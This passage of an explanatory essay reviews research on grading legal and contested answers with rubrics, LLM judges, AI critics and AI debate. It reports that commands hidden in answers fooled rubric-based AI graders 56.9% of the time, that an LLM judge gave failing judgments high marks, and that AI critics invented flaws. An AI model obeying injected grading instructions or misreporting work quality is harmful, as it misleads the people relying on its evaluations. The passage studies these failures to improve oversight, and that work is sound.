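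The rubric is worse at recognising bad advice. The memo with five flaws doesn't address whether a court would shorten the restriction, but it could still score seven points on the other rows, even though following it might put Tom in breach of contract. According to Nagl, the literature recommends that examiners define cardinal errors in advance, which are errors grave enough to fail the work on their own. Tom's lawyer could add a rule failing any memo that advises him to start without considering a shortened restriction. But she can write that rule only if she already knows that courts shorten restrictions, and a rubric she wrote before interviewing Tom would not mention the customer list.

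### Eight ways to grade a legal answer

Nagl compares eight methods of grading legal answers. Three use an LLM judge (a large language model that scores or compares pieces of work), and a fourth can use one.

| Method | A result from legal work |
|---|---|
| An expert grades freely | Can recognise a defensible answer that nobody foresaw, but one expert's grades are only moderately reliable |
| An expert grades with a rubric | On a German mock exam, graders' marks spread over 2.94 points with a point scheme and 5.25 without |
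| Multiple choice and similar formats | GPT-4's help raised law students' results by 29 percentile points here but not at all on essays |
| Software compares the wording with a reference answer | Correlated with experts' scores for legal summaries at only .13 to .21 on one common measure |
| An LLM judge has a reference answer | On Swiss exams, passed a statistical test of whether it could stand in for a human expert |
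| An LLM judge has general criteria | Correlated with human grades near zero on German criminal-law papers, but at .76 on other German cases when it also had a reference solution |
| An LLM judge has a rubric for the task | Correlated with professors' grades at .78 to .93 on four US exams, against .66 to .80 with a bare prompt |
| A person or an LLM judge compares two answers | Attorneys recovered a known order of quality far better than they did with rubrics |

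Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the task does the most to bring LLM judges into agreement with human graders. In *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer and colleagues, 2026), one of the studies Nagl reviews, giving an LLM judge the sample solution and the grading scheme raised its chance-corrected agreement with human graders from .31 to .60 on criminal-law papers and from .58 to .91 on public-law papers. The scheme helped GPT-5 more than the solution did, perhaps because a solution doesn't show how much each step is worth. But giving both to GPT-5.1 lowered its agreement with the human graders, and the study covered only 87 scripts.

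These correlations also don't show that a judge's grades are right. As Nagl points out, a judge that gave every script three points too many could still correlate perfectly with the human graders. Some candidates who should have failed would then pass.

The most important gap for wicked domains is that nobody has properly tested whether LLM judges give credit for defensible alternative answers. *BenGER*, a set of German case solutions that Nagl helped to create, gives some reason for concern. An LLM judge with a reference solution disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results that candidates had reached by a different route. A judge that applied the rubric for Tom's case could also misjudge an unfamiliar argument, since it would still have to decide whether the argument "uses the facts".

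Nagl proposes testing an AI judge on altered answers before anyone relies on it. For example, padding an answer or adding instructions to the judge should not raise its score, and taking a defensible alternative path should not lower it. In attacks on rubric-based graders that Nagl cites, commands hidden in the answer succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. The examiner should also form a view before seeing the machine's grade, as on a human panel. Each safeguard has some support, but nobody has shown that they work together. Nagl is building such a judge and acknowledges a possible bias towards rubrics. Using an AI judge with these safeguards may also save less work than one would hope. In one calculus exam, people had to grade about 70% of the items themselves for the results to be as accurate as human grading.

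### Comparing two answers

The best evidence against rubrics comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks under varying instructions, with three intended levels of quality. Attorneys judged the answers by comparing pairs and by scoring with rubrics. The average rank correlation with the intended order was .908 for comparisons and .150 for rubrics, and the comparisons took less than half the time.

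The difference is much smaller for single judgements, where comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%. Comparisons do so well overall because random mistakes cancel out. The attorneys made 1,530 comparisons, or 51 per task. If each pair of levels was compared 17 times, and each comparison is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. A client who asks just one lawyer which of two memos is better can expect a right answer only 66.9% of the time.

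The attorneys also produced about 51 rubric scores per task, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why the rubrics did so badly. The rubrics may have rewarded elements that all three versions contained, or the attorneys may have relied on surface cues, such as polish, that the rubrics didn't measure when comparing versions. Nagl adds that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers.

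The answer that wins a comparison may still be wrong, as with the law professors' choices. A preference alone also gives Tom no reasons that he can check, which is why Nagl still favours rubrics for exams.

### A judge that gave failing work high marks

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports the most worrying test of an LLM judge. It used the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Three AI models each wrote a judgment in the exam's practice case. The official committee marked the judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o, which was given both the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, marked them separately.

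| Author of the judgment | Total from committee | Total from GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, committee (out of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o graded leniently and also rated Bielik's judgment nearly as high as the others. Subtracting 50 points from each of its totals would bring them closer to the committee's but would leave Bielik's just as close to the others. The committee found that Bielik's judgment contained no real legal reasoning and was dated before the appeal. The committee would have failed all three judgments for cardinal errors, regardless of their points.

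The committee's and GPT-4o's marks were much closer on style and language. The committee gave 7 points out of 10 to both GPT-4.1 and Claude, and GPT-4o gave both 8. The polished writing briefly misled people too. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the committee, which saw otherwise only on closer reading.

The study is too small to show how LLM judges perform in general, since it covers only three texts and one judge, which is now an old model. The criteria were also broad. For example, 30 points depended on the use of "existing, necessary and applicable laws", whereas a rubric written for the case would have listed the relevant provisions. The human marking, at least as the paper summarises it, also seems inconsistent. Claude was apparently faulted for naming one adjudicator when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the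 case needed one. But an error of that size could not explain gaps of 50 points or more.

### AI critics

An AI critic lists what seems wrong with a piece of work, and a person then checks each objection. This helps if checking an objection is easier than finding the flaw. If one objection is that Tom's memo omits a ruling on shortened restrictions, he can look the ruling up, but he may not be able to tell whether it applies to him.

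In an early experiment, Saunders and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that larger models were better critics, but their own summaries were also harder to criticise. Evaluators may therefore still miss flaws in a stronger model's work, even with better critiques to help them.

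McAleese and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained an AI critic to review computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026). The critic also found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. It sometimes invented bugs, but a person working with it reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone.

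A later paper, *PRISM* (2026), counted invented objections more systematically in a test of AI systems that review scientific papers. It classed about 3.6% of the flaws one system reported as invented, and about 16.2% of those another reported. All the invented flaws were minor. Some systems also caught a larger number of critical flaws than human reviewers, who tended to raise fewer and more targeted objections.

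Guttenbeil (2026), a lawyer, had a much worse experience. In *Hallucinated scepticism*, he writes that AI manufactures weak points "almost every time" he asks it to tear apart his strongest documents. This is an impression, not a measured rate, and the request itself probably makes the problem worse, because a system told to attack a strong document may invent a flaw rather than report that there are few.

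A critic's invented objections matter more when the evaluator can't recognise them. Suppose a report has 100 passages, 10 of them flawed, and a critic objects to 8 of the flawed passages and 9 of the sound ones. Suppose also that accepting a correct objection fixes a passage and accepting an invented one spoils it.

| How the evaluator responds | Flaws fixed | Sound passages spoiled | Flawed passages at the end |
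|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every objection | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Accepts half of each kind at random | 4 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Accepts 90% of correct objections and 10% of invented ones | 7.2 | 0.9 | 3.7 |

The same critic greatly helps the third evaluator and slightly harms the other two. A housing lawyer checking a memo on a lease might resemble the third evaluator, and her client might resemble the second.

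Asking for more critiques finds more flaws but also raises more false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* combines several independent readings of the same material and counts an error as found if any reading flags it. If each reading had a 50% chance of flagging each flaw and a 10% chance of flagging each sound passage, three independent readings would together flag 87.5% of the flaws (1 − 0.5³) but also 27% of the sound passages (1 − 0.9³). The paper sensibly reports false alarms next to every figure for errors found.

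A critic can also find the right weakness and misjudge how much it matters. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system that attempts open mathematical problems and uses a critic to check its proofs. On one problem, the critic accepted a proof that human referees later rejected because it relied on a claim nobody had proved. GPT-5.5 Pro, given the same proof, partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified the gap as serious only after it was given a human solution. On another problem, the system's own critic rejected the solution at every stage, although the referees considered it correct apart from minor revisions.

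In mathematics, the referees could settle both disputes, but if a critic calls the missing appeal ruling a minor omission, Tom has no human solution to compare the memo with. When the system worked on a third problem, a critic that had followed the earlier work accepted incomplete versions seven times, while a fresh critic rejected all of them. This suggests that Tom's lawyer could take the easy precaution of giving the memo to a new critic that hasn't seen the earlier discussion.

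### Debate and consultancy

Usually no one answers an AI critic's objections, so an evaluator may never hear a good reply to a bad one. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers and respond to each other over several rounds. A person or a weaker AI model then judges which answer is correct. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose.

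Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer the experimenters assign. That answer is typically right half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opponent.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both on 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued, and the judges were either people without expertise or other AI models. The table shows how often judges were right before and after hearing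 the arguments.

| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People, science and technology claims (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology claims (Carro and colleagues) | – | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology claims (Carro and colleagues) | – | 85.3% → 78.9% |

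In the COVID-19 experiment, the consultant was persuasive whether or not it was right. When it argued against judges who had started with the correct answer, only 49.3% of them kept that answer. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. They were also 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the advantage was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

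Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. It was .231 after debate and .335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" to every question would score .25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

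Consultancy is a weak opponent, because few people would keep using an adviser that was wrong half the time. The figures from Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how a better adviser would compare. Their judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions where the consultant defended the truth and 37% of those where it defended a falsehood. If a consultant is right with probability *c*, and people respond to it in the same way, their accuracy is

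.84*c* + .37(1 − *c*)

This reaches debate's 70% when *c* is about .70. Someone whose adviser is right more often than that would do better just to follow its advice. Debate is most useful to people who don't know how reliable their adviser is, as is usually true of a client being advised on whether to settle.

The human result from Carro and colleagues is encouraging but weaker than their paper's title suggests. The people who judged debates started below 50%, so even random guessing afterwards would have been expected to raise their score. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, and if everyone in a group that size guessed at random, it would reach the later score of 57.6% about one time in 11. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, on which accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own test of that rise gives a *p*-value of 1.0,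 so it is no evidence for this claim. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The contrast with AI judges is also less clear than it looks, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were already right about 85% of the time and had much less room to improve than people who started at 41%. Claude's accuracy fell. This could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that debate is harmless. When panels of similar AI judges deliberated, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. In more diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

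Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps AI judges. In their version, one model proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees, so neither has to defend an answer it believes is false. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They tested five combinations of models on 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, scoring accuracy with equal weight on recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with letting the judge hear only the proposer, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three combinations and made no clear difference in the other two.

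Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two combinations where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less themselves once they had a critic. This drop in checking looks a lot like automation bias. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

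They also found that a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If this holds for people, Tom's lawyer could ask for one independent critique instead of a debate, as long as she checks it.

### Debates without a right answer

Like the studies of AI explanations, all of these experiments needed questions with known answers, so the claim that debate improves judgement on contested legal or ethical questions is an inference. Elasky and colleagues likewise call it a hypothesis that their results transfer to domains where software can't check the answers.

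The inference is most plausible for the parts of a contested question that have answers. One such part is whether courts in Tom's state can shorten a restriction. A debater who says they can't is at a disadvantage if its opponent can quote the appeal ruling. Earlier experiments support this. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped more when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see than when the judge could read it too. Part of the benefit seems to come from having the debaters find the relevant passage, which Tom needs because he hasn't read the cases.

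Winning a debate is much weaker evidence of being right when both answers are defensible. If two AI systems debated whether Anna's doctor should tell Ruth about the gene, neither would be defending the only right answer, and the winner might just have argued better. The doctor could still learn a lot from the debate, because it would give her strong versions of both cases and the main objections to each, which she needs to judge whether either answer is defensible. But choosing a winner would add little, and could make her more confident than the reasons justify.

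### Splitting a judgement into parts

An evaluator may be able to break a contested question into smaller ones until each is easy to check. Rubrics divide the question into criteria, and debate narrows a dispute to the claim on which everything else depends. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, one of debate's inventors, doubt breaking questions down will be enough for the hardest fuzzy tasks.

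Their first reason is that some of the parts will be fuzzy too. Tom's question divides into four parts. Anyone can find out whether the clause lasts two years by reading the contract, and a lawyer can look up whether courts can shorten it. But competent lawyers may disagree about how likely a judge is to find it unreasonable, and no ruling settles how much risk Tom should accept for the sake of the job. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. That is probably true of Tom's question, since at least two of its parts have answers, but they regard it as an open question for the research tasks they are concerned with.

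Their second reason is that correct answers to the parts can be hard to combine. Suppose Tom is free to work only if the judge both finds the clause unreasonable and refuses to shorten it, and his lawyer correctly gives each a 50% chance. If the two are independent, his chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. But a judge who dislikes non-compete clauses is more likely to do both. Tom's chance is 50% if the same judges who would find the clause unreasonable would also refuse to shorten it, and zero if those judges would always shorten it. An evaluator who checked only the two separate estimates would approve any of these totals.
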